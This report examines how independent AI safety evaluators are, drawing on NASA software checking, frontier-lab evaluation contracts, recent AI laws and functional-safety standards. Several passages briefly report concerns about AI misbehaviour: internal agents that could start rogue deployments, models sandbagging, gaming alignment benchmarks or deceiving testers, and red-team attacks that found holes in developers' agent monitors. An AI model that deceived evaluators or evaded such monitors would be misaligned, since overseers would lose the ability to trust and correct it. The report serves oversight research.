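# How independent AI safety evaluators need to be, and how to structure that independence

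## What does it mean for an AI safety evaluator to be independent?

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety claims and practices. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some evaluators belong to governments, like the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are commercial firms or nonprofits. Among the most active is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. Developers have begun to promise outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company signed a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. "Independent" can mean several things in such a pledge, and an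 evaluator can be independent in one sense but not in another.

### What an evaluation is, and who carries it out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. "Verification" is the narrower task of confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. "Assessment" covers both.

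The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's main techniques. In automated tests, a model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against rubrics written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model and its safeguards by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The institute starts with a round of automated tests, which takes a few days. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of closer work, then to several weeks of expert testing if the concern persists.

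Evaluators can also examine how a company uses AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down.

A developer uses such results to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient to release the model as planned, or whether to strengthen them first or hold the model back. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. However, a good result does not certify that a model is safe, and the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for an evaluator to make that claim.

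The usual terms for types of evaluator come from product testing. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, a first-party assessment is one that the provider of a product performs itself. This includes internal audits run by a consultant under the provider's control. A second party has an interest in the product as a user, like a bank that tests a model before buying it. ISO/IEC also counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Most people in AI use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the developer. The AI Security Institute, a state body, calls its own work third-party evaluation.

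The same standard distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An honest employee may be impartial without being independent. An outside group whose donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe is independent of developers but may still lean towards alarming findings.

### Three kinds of independence

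Software engineers developed a more detailed way to classify independence. In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Academies examined how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's flight software. In *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, the committee distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence.

**Technical independence** means that the evaluator chooses its own questions, methods and tools. The committee valued it because a fresh viewpoint catches subtle errors that developers' own tests miss. Where developers and checkers had to share a tool, the committee wanted the checkers to test the tool too, in case it masked errors. METR showed this kind of independence in two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that a report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because a survey on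 model use had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. This criticism drew on METR's own earlier research into how badly people calibrate their answers to such surveys. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator has much less technical independence when it comments on tests that the developer designed. In 2025, for example, METR made recommendations about OpenAI's experiments on its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI decided how to follow them up (METR, *Updates*).

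**Managerial independence** means that the evaluator does not report to the people responsible for the product or its release. The Shuttle committee wanted checkers to present their findings to the developers and to the management above them at the same time, so the developers could not filter them. The AI Security Institute has this independence because it answers to the British government. A developer's in-house safety team lacks it if the executive who wants the launch also supervises the team. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. The Shuttle committee also treated the choice of what to test as part of managerial independence. For AI, that choice fits better under methods and tools, because a nonprofit that answers to nobody at the developer can still agree to test only what the developer proposes.

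**Financial independence** means that the evaluated party cannot use money to influence the evaluator. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use large amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to bill for model use, so its financial independence is substantial but incomplete. A testing firm that depends on fees from a few developers has little financial independence. A contract can guarantee the same fee regardless of the result, but Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient because the firm may still expect its next contract or continued access to depend on a favourable finding.

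In practice, an evaluator can have one of these three kinds of independence and lack another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program. But part of its money for checking software came from the Shuttle program, so the National Academies committee judged that it was not financially independent.

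### Who publishes, and who can stop a release

Even an evaluator with all three may be unable to publish the evidence behind its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on extensive confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic held a redaction right, the contractual power to remove non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions and know about the redactions, but they cannot check most of the evidence themselves.

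Release authority, the power to decide that a product may be shipped, is another separate matter. It stays with the developer unless a law or contract gives it to someone else. When the developer keeps it, an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can rely only on persuasion and publicity, and a right to redact the evaluator's findings can weaken the publicity.

### Three failures that independence should prevent

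People ask for independent evaluators because they fear different things, and the fears call for different protections.

In the crudest failure of independence, an evaluator deliberately softens or omits an unwelcome finding for the sake of a fee, a future job, a shareholding or being invited back. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

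An evaluator acting in good faith can still be biased without realizing it. One who eats lunch with the developers, comes to like them and learns their reasons may give their arguments more credit than a stranger would. The National Academies committee warned that checkers who work inside a development team risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". Psychologists call the wider pattern groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and help one another explain away warnings.

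An honest and unbiased evaluator can still share the developer's blind spots, missing a danger because it has the same training, tools and assumptions. NASA reports that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, even though its best engineers had worked on both, and that new methods and perspectives revealed issues that could affect crew safety. This account comes from guidance promoting NASA's independent checking program, so it isn't neutral about the program's value, but the late discoveries are hard to explain by corruption or friendship.

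AI evaluation is especially prone to this last failure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra notes that developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. An outsider who runs the same benchmark will get the same reassuring number and make the same mistake.

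No single remedy deals with all of this. If a charity pays an evaluator's entire budget, the developer can no longer buy a favorable report with fees, but it can still threaten to withdraw access. The charity's money also doesn't prevent the loyalties that grow over months in a shared office, or provide a better test. Keeping the evaluator out of the office reduces those loyalties but may also hide evidence it needs. New methods help with blind spots, but an evaluator with excellent methods can still bury its findings if its next contract depends on silence. Some remedies even undermine others. For example, an evaluator that recruits the developer's former employees gains knowledge of its systems, but those recruits also bring the developer's habits of thought and sometimes own its shares.

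### Closeness and knowledge

The people who know most about a frontier model, and can see most of it, usually work for the company that built it or have recently left. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's own statements may draw on inside knowledge but carry a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of that conflict but often see too little to judge the risk. Many specialists also hold equity in frontier developers, and a rule that excluded them all could leave too few qualified auditors. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in test design, where companies have a conflict of interest over their own models but good tests require information and skill.

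Developers tend to stress what outsiders can add to work the company has already done. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, presents third-party assessment as a way, "where appropriate", to confirm safety claims, bring in independent methods and supplement expertise. This approach addresses blind spots fairly well but protects less against favour or bias, because the developer still decides when an outside check is appropriate.

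Distance also costs time. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team sat from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. The committee described four common arrangements:

- In the classical form, all three kinds of independence hold. For the Trident submarine, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it.
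- In the modified form, a separate company does the checking but takes its direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.
- Internal checkers work for the developer under a different manager.
- Embedded checkers work beside the developers and report to the same level of management.

Communication gets easier from the first arrangement to the last, but peer pressure grows. The committee thought embedded checkers could "only barely" count as independent.

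In AI, "embedded" has come to mean a less compromised arrangement, in which an outside evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, but their own organisation employs and directs them. Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October 2026. It said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

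Early results support combining inside access with outside management. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and by October a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An evaluator without inside access could not have reached those systems. But three weeks is too short to show much about how an evaluator's judgement holds up after a year among the same colleagues.

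### Two older answers

Brundage and colleagues find perhaps the richest analogies for AI in financial auditing. But financial auditors mostly review accounts for a period that has ended, whereas frontier AI evaluators have to judge a hazard before or while people are exposed to it. Evaluators in functional safety and clinical trial monitoring have to do the same, and the two fields have handled closeness between evaluators and those they evaluate in different ways.

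Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps malfunctions in electronic and software systems, such as those in chemical plants or car brakes, from causing harm. Under its standards, checkers should be more independent when the hazard is greater. A colleague who did not do the work may check a minor function, but a separate department or organisation should check one whose failure would be grave. Independence in AI evaluation requires time, money and scarce experts, so a scale that matches the degree of independence to the hazard is more useful than demanding as much independence as possible.

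The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the drug's maker, often pays for the study and stands to gain from a good result. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the confidential results as they accumulate and advise whether the trial should continue. The sponsor typically pays the committee too, and the committee can only recommend stopping the trial, not order it. An evaluator inside a frontier developer works under much the same conditions, because it sees secret data, depends on the company for access, and may have to tell that company to stop.

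## How independent are frontier model evaluations today, and what do the rules require?

Developers themselves run most of the safety evaluations they report when they release a frontier model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. It matches each evaluation to the organisation that ran it, and each organisation to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card.

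A small number of organizations carry out the outside evaluations. The same evaluators appear in the system cards of several developers, and some are funded by developers they help evaluate. The money comes from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. This concentration can weaken independence even where no developer pays, because evaluators who share a funder may also share its view of which dangers deserve attention. A second opinion from another of that funder's grantees may therefore add less than it seems to.

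The mapping counts only the outside tests that developers cite in their system cards, so it misses tests they chose not to cite and tests run after a card came out. It also counts a quick benchmark run the same as a month of expert red teaming. Its funding links come from what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss some evaluators that have developer money. The 68% is a fair measure of whose work developers present to the public, but only a rough guide to how much outside scrutiny their models get.

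The balance also varies by subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 outside sources on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour. The developers' own reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and declining in some areas.

Few outside organisations evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues name four specialised private organisations (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They mostly test what models can do, and seldom assess a company's security or governance. Only a few developers take part, all voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most outside evaluators have had no access to companies' live internal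 systems, so they struggle to judge whether internal safeguards are sufficient.

### The usual contract

Where no law requires an outside evaluation, the developer decides whether one happens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, provides for third-party tests only if the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% for third-party replication because the framework does not commit OpenAI to having outsiders repeat its tests unless its leadership asks for it.

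OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms on which the company works with outside evaluators. They receive early versions of unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed so that they can measure the models' underlying abilities. For GPT-5, several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal deliberate underperformance that the answers alone would not show. In return, evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers all of them compensation in money or free use of its models, though some decline it, and no payment depends on the results.

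The contract excerpts in the post are stricter than the post's description of them. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication and does not limit its grounds for refusing. Confidential information includes the evaluator's work product, the terms of the agreement, and anything the evaluator produced with a model version that is not publicly available on the planned publication date. If an evaluator caught an early version of a model deceiving its testers, and OpenAI released only a later version, the evaluator would still need permission to describe the deception. In one excerpt, confidentiality expires after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

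As written, this is a stronger power than the redaction right Anthropic held over METR, under which METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. It has also approved substantial reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1. These approvals are somewhat reassuring, but readers can't tell from them what evaluators left out because they expected a refusal.

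The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, gathered similar details for models from 2025, largely from the companies' survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early snapshot of the model | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
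| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Model without safety training or filters | By evaluators, after company review; no approval needed for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Queries with safety filters off | Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | More than 5 weeks | Model without safety training or filters | By evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
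| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Model without safety training or filters | By evaluators, without company approval, after release |

For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

Some details behind the table weaken the evaluators' position further. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was already in broad use within OpenAI, too late to guard against dangers from that internal use. Google's evaluators chose their own methods, but Google's experts then received the raw data and rated the severity of the harms. Neither Google nor xAI named its evaluators, so readers can't check their funding or competence. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard disclosure that would close this gap. Each evaluation report would identify the auditor and describe the evaluation's scope, methods and access, its protections against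 interference, and who reviewed the work.

### What developers want from outsiders

Developers make the case for outside assessment through the Frontier Model Forum, which describes three functions for it. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing the argument from the results to the release decision. Repeating a test is especially useful when, for example, a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold. "Robustness" means outsiders apply their own methods or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. A safety claim deserves more confidence if a second method also supports it. "Supplementation" means outside specialists help with the developer's internal testing, for instance by designing a biosecurity test that the company lacks the knowledge to create.

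The forum has practical reasons for leaving the timing and depth of each assessment to developers. Qualified experts are scarce, full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and some tests would expose trade secrets. OpenAI reasoned similarly about the gpt-oss experiments on which METR advised. Its staff had trained versions of the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with the downloadable weights. Few organisations beyond the major labs could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review it. It changed the experiments in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected the others.

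That was a useful check, but a reviewer who works within the developer's approach can find only some of the problems. The forum acknowledges that a review of methods can't catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test. Supplementation adds expertise but little independence, since the outsiders are in effect extra staff. The forum even accepts that employees who are "sufficiently independent" of the testing teams could carry out open-ended assessments. It lists independent judgement as a mark of a good assessment, but proposes no limits on fees and no right to publish. It also wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". If the developer decides what is necessary, an evaluator may never learn that a relevant system exists.

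### What evaluators want from developers

The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside evaluation, asks for much more. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for embedded evaluators, it published an open letter on the terms. More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

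- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
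- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. This requires some protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues after bad news.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The condition on publishing conflicts most directly with current practice. It would replace an open-ended power to approve publication, like the one in OpenAI's contracts, with a short list of reasons for removing text. The fourth condition addresses the fear of losing the next contract, which fixed fees alone would not remove. But the letter does not specify where the secure funding would come from, and its conditions do not include any power to stop a release.

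The letter also sets looser requirements for evaluators than for developers. An evaluator could earn all its income from one developer and still meet the first condition, as long as its fees didn't depend on its findings. If its staff held shares in the developer, the evaluator would only have to disclose and mitigate the conflict. Several signatories have an interest in the outcome because they lead organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work from the policy, but many others are academics with no evaluation business.

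The letter cites AEF-1, which sets out defined terms for evaluations, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. Early adopters include SecureBio, METR (in its Frontier Risk Report) and Transluce, a research group that has used it for a mental health evaluation. A standard like this helps evaluators ask for the same things, but it cannot make a developer agree to them. The letter calls for authorities to codify and enforce such conditions.

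### What the rules require

When one of the main rules calls for an evaluator, the developer, rather than a regulator, chooses it. The rules differ more in what the evaluator must examine and in how much they specify about its independence.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the loosest of these frameworks. President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord asks each company for four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks that the controls work, a separate assessment by an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone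 involved. The board committee strengthens managerial independence because it lets evaluators bypass executives who want a launch.

Under the accord, however, the evaluator assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the document at length, but neither that account nor Mascellino's mentions a test of independence, a deadline or a duty to publish the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

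The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. They can skip this evaluation if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if they cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because there are so few evaluators, a company could truthfully claim the second exception.

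The code does more for technical independence than for financial independence. Signatories must give evaluators enough time, computing power and information, as well as deep access, such as a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, a developer could use the questions to train its next model to pass the tests. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, but a firm could meet these requirements even if all its income came from the developer.

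In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly transparency laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any, so the company decides who evaluates its models and how independent the evaluator is. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar disclosure requirement and adds an audit. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, large developers there must hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, so it partly sets the standards it is audited against.

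The most detailed rules are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. They drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would create two separate checks: an audit for large developers and a stricter review for the very largest (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

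The audit requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own published framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the results. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could take the job if its employees own shares in the developer, or if it relies on the developer for free use of its models. The auditor's report must at least disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. Auditors would have access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, although the developer could make them read documents on its premises and limit the notes they take.

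Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" with a government licence. This verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether it has kept its promises. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, much as the National Academies committee wanted for the Space Shuttle. The public would see a redacted version, but the government could read the full report and rule on whether the redactions went too far. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend the model.

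The bill also gives verifiers a reason to point out problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so it would not owe them damages for carelessness.

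Applicants for a licence would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would define what that means, and would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, expects it to draw former engineers from major AI companies into a competitive market of verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether these engineers may keep shares in their former employers. Competition may also lead developers to choose the most lenient verifier. Supporters expect each verifier's track record to discourage this, but a record takes years to build, and catastrophes are rare enough that a lenient verifier could look good for a long time.

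The bill would also bar states from imposing their own requirements for frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, criticises the clause and objects that the sponsors dropped the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. Dropping them could also hamper auditors, who often depend on employees to tell them where to look.

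## How does functional safety match independence to risk, and where has it failed?

Most rules for AI evaluation call for independence without specifying how much. Engineers who design electronic safety systems for industrial plants and cars specified it in the 1990s. Their general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets how independent a safety system's assessors must be based on the harm a failure could cause and how reliable the system has to be. Individual industries have adapted the standard, as carmakers did in ISO 26262.

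A typical safety function detects gas at an industrial facility. In a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen describes one that starts when gas reaches a detector and ends when the control system issues an alarm or a shutdown command. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, so it must fail less than once per hundred times gas appears.

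Engineers can use the record of similar parts to estimate how often hardware will break, but they have no comparable figure for their own mistakes in specifying, designing or installing the system. IEC 61508 treats only hardware reliability as suited to calculation and leaves protection against design mistakes to judgement, in a passage that ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012) quotes in its guidance on the car standard. Engineers are badly placed to judge whether they have guarded against their own mistakes, so IEC 61508 gives that job to somebody else.

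### What the assessor does

The job is formally called a functional safety assessment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from an industry group, distinguishes it from two narrower checks: an audit, which establishes whether staff follow the company's safety procedures, and validation, which establishes whether the finished system meets its specification. A plant could pass both even if its specification left out its worst hazard, so an assessor also has to judge whether the requirements are complete and sufficient. The FRONTIER Act would divide the work between auditors and verifiers in a similar way.

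Clause 8 of the standard's first edition (IEC, 1997) gives assessors access to everyone involved in any stage of the work and to all relevant information and equipment. They should also assess the engineers' tools, such as compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions), because a faulty tool can put errors into a sound design. They can work alongside the project from the start, and they must complete at least one assessment before the hazard is present, which at a gas plant means before any gas flows. In each new assessment, they check whether the company acted on the last one's recommendations.

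In practice an assessment can be brief. Lundteigen describes one or two people preparing for a few days and then spending a day or two on site, where they interview staff and spot-check the main documents. The 61508 Association adds that assessors almost always rely on evidence from audits, which are usually part of the company's own quality management. A very independent assessor may therefore be judging evidence collected by much less independent people.

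After the assessment, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Clause 8 gives the assessor no power to keep a plant shut, and the owner remains responsible for its safety. But an owner who started up a plant after a rejection would struggle to show in court that they had taken reasonable care, which safety law in most developed countries requires. The 61508 Association presents assessments as evidence of that care.

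### Who may assess what

The standard recognises three types of assessor: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. It matches them to the risk in two tables. The first is based on the consequence of a failure and covers hazard analysis, planning, installation and operation. The second is based on SIL and covers building the system's hardware and software. Both follow the same pattern, so they can be combined into one table, although a consequence and the SIL beside it are not equivalent.

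| Consequence of a failure | SIL | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Sufficient | Optional | Optional |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Sufficient for a simple, familiar design | Recommended for a complex or novel one | Optional |
| Several deaths | 3 | Insufficient | Sufficient for a simple, familiar design | Recommended for a complex or novel one |
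| Very many deaths | 4 | Insufficient | Insufficient | Recommended in every case |

The two middle rows allow either a weaker or a stronger option. The standard lists factors that should move a company towards the stronger one: little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design, novel technology, and a lack of standardised features. When the stronger option applies, the weaker one counts as "not recommended". If no industry standard decides between the options, the company should record the reasons for its choice.

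Suppose a company has installed twenty nearly identical shutdown systems at SIL 3. One of its own departments may assess another like them. If the company switches to an unfamiliar type of controller, it should bring in an independent organisation, even though an accident would kill no more people than before. The company now knows less about how the design can go wrong, and its engineers have no record of similar systems to rely on. The standard also sets stricter competence requirements for assessors when the design is newer or the consequences are worse.

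When one system performs several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be, so a company can't average a dangerous function with harmless ones. *AI Assurance Levels*, a proposed four-step scale for audits of AI developers, similarly grades audits by how much confidence they can give.

The current edition dates from 2010. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from an automation company that sells such assessments, explains its SIL table in much the same way. An independent person may assess a SIL 2 system, though a department is preferable; a department may assess a SIL 3 system, though an organisation is preferable; and only an independent organisation may assess a SIL 4 system.

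No degree of assessor independence is enough for some technology. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Engineers specify a conventional safety system in advance and can review its code line by line. An AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, its workings are hard to inspect, and it may behave unexpectedly. An assessor from a completely separate organisation would have the same trouble as the developer deciding whether such a system met its requirements. ISO and IEC published a technical report on possible approaches in 2024 and are working to turn it into a standard.

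### How strict the scale is

The scale is less strict than the table suggests. In the first edition, the table's entries are recommendations, and a company may use a less independent assessor if it records its reasons. A note to clause 8 also allows an "independent organisation" to be part of the same company, if it has the right skills and is separate from the main developers in its management and other resources. Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required for functional*, a support page the automation company updated in 2025, still gives customers this advice. Under the same note, small firms may have to hire an outsider even where the table requires only an independent person.

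The scale therefore deals mainly with managerial independence. Separate resources add some financial independence from the project, but none from the company. The Johnson Space Center's safety office, which the Shuttle program funded, would have had trouble meeting even this modest condition. But clause 8 sets no limits on an outside assessor's fees, shareholdings or prospects of another contract. It is also weak on technical independence. The managers responsible for the safety of the work must approve the assessment plan, including its scope, before the assessment starts. A manager who dislikes a line of inquiry can contest it then, although the assessor must also approve the plan and has a right to see everything relevant.

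In Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), James Lynskey, a consultant who trains engineers in the standard, reports that companies still widely misunderstand its independence requirements. He says they reuse an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2 on a SIL 3 project, and often notice the problem only after the assessors have been placed in the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. Intertek sells independent assessments for SIL 3 and above, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the mistake is plausible, because a colleague who could assess a simple SIL 2 system is not independent enough to assess a SIL 3 one.

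### How the car industry does it

ISO 26262 replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The rating depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether they could still control the outcome. In ISO's example, a car jerks as it starts to cross an intersection. Engineers would consider how badly a collision could hurt people, how often cars start across intersections, and whether the driver could still avoid a crash.

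Cars also have a finer scale of independence. The website 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* lists its four levels as they appear in the 2018 edition:

- **I0:** the check is advisable but optional. If the company does it, the checker must be someone other than the author of the work.
- **I1:** the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
- **I2:** the checker must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
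- **I3:** the checker must come from another department or organisation, which is independent of the one responsible for the work in its management, resources and release authority.

Under the last condition of I3, a head of the airbag department who can release the airbag must not also control the department that assesses it. Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 has the assessor recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The assessor cannot veto the release. A conditional acceptance or a rejection can lead to a second assessment of whether the company has corrected the faults.

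Both the required independence and the need for an assessment rise with the ASIL. Under ISO's 2012 guidance, a system rated C or D gets a functional safety assessment. At B, the company may omit the assessment or do a less rigorous one. At A, the standard makes no recommendation for or against an assessment.

Suppose a carmaker rates an airbag D because it could fire while someone is driving normally, and a small rear light A because its failure would rarely hurt anyone. The light needs no functional safety assessment, although somebody still has to review its hazard analysis and safety analyses. The airbag needs a full assessment, and the carmaker appoints the person who does it. The D rating requires that person to meet I3, the strictest level of independence. An engineer from another team with a different supervisor would meet I2, but not I3 if both teams belonged to the department that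 releases the airbag. To meet I3, the carmaker could use an outside firm or a separate safety department with its own managers and budget.

The review of the light's hazard analysis matters because the developer does the analysis that produces the rating, and a lower rating means less scrutiny. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to rate a hazard too low. ISO 26262 counters this by requiring a confirmation review of the hazard analysis even at ASIL A. Without such a check, a graded system would let the developer decide how closely others look at its work.

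In ISO's airbag example, the design has two accelerometers facing in different directions and two separate firing circuits, and the airbag inflates only if both circuits close. When engineers rely on this kind of duplication to meet a safety requirement, the assessor has to confirm that they analysed whether a single cause could make both parts fail. ISO 26262's four levels of independence contain no similar test for people. An assessor from another department may have trained at the same university as the designer, learned the job from the same manuals and made the same assumptions, and would still count as fully independent under I3.

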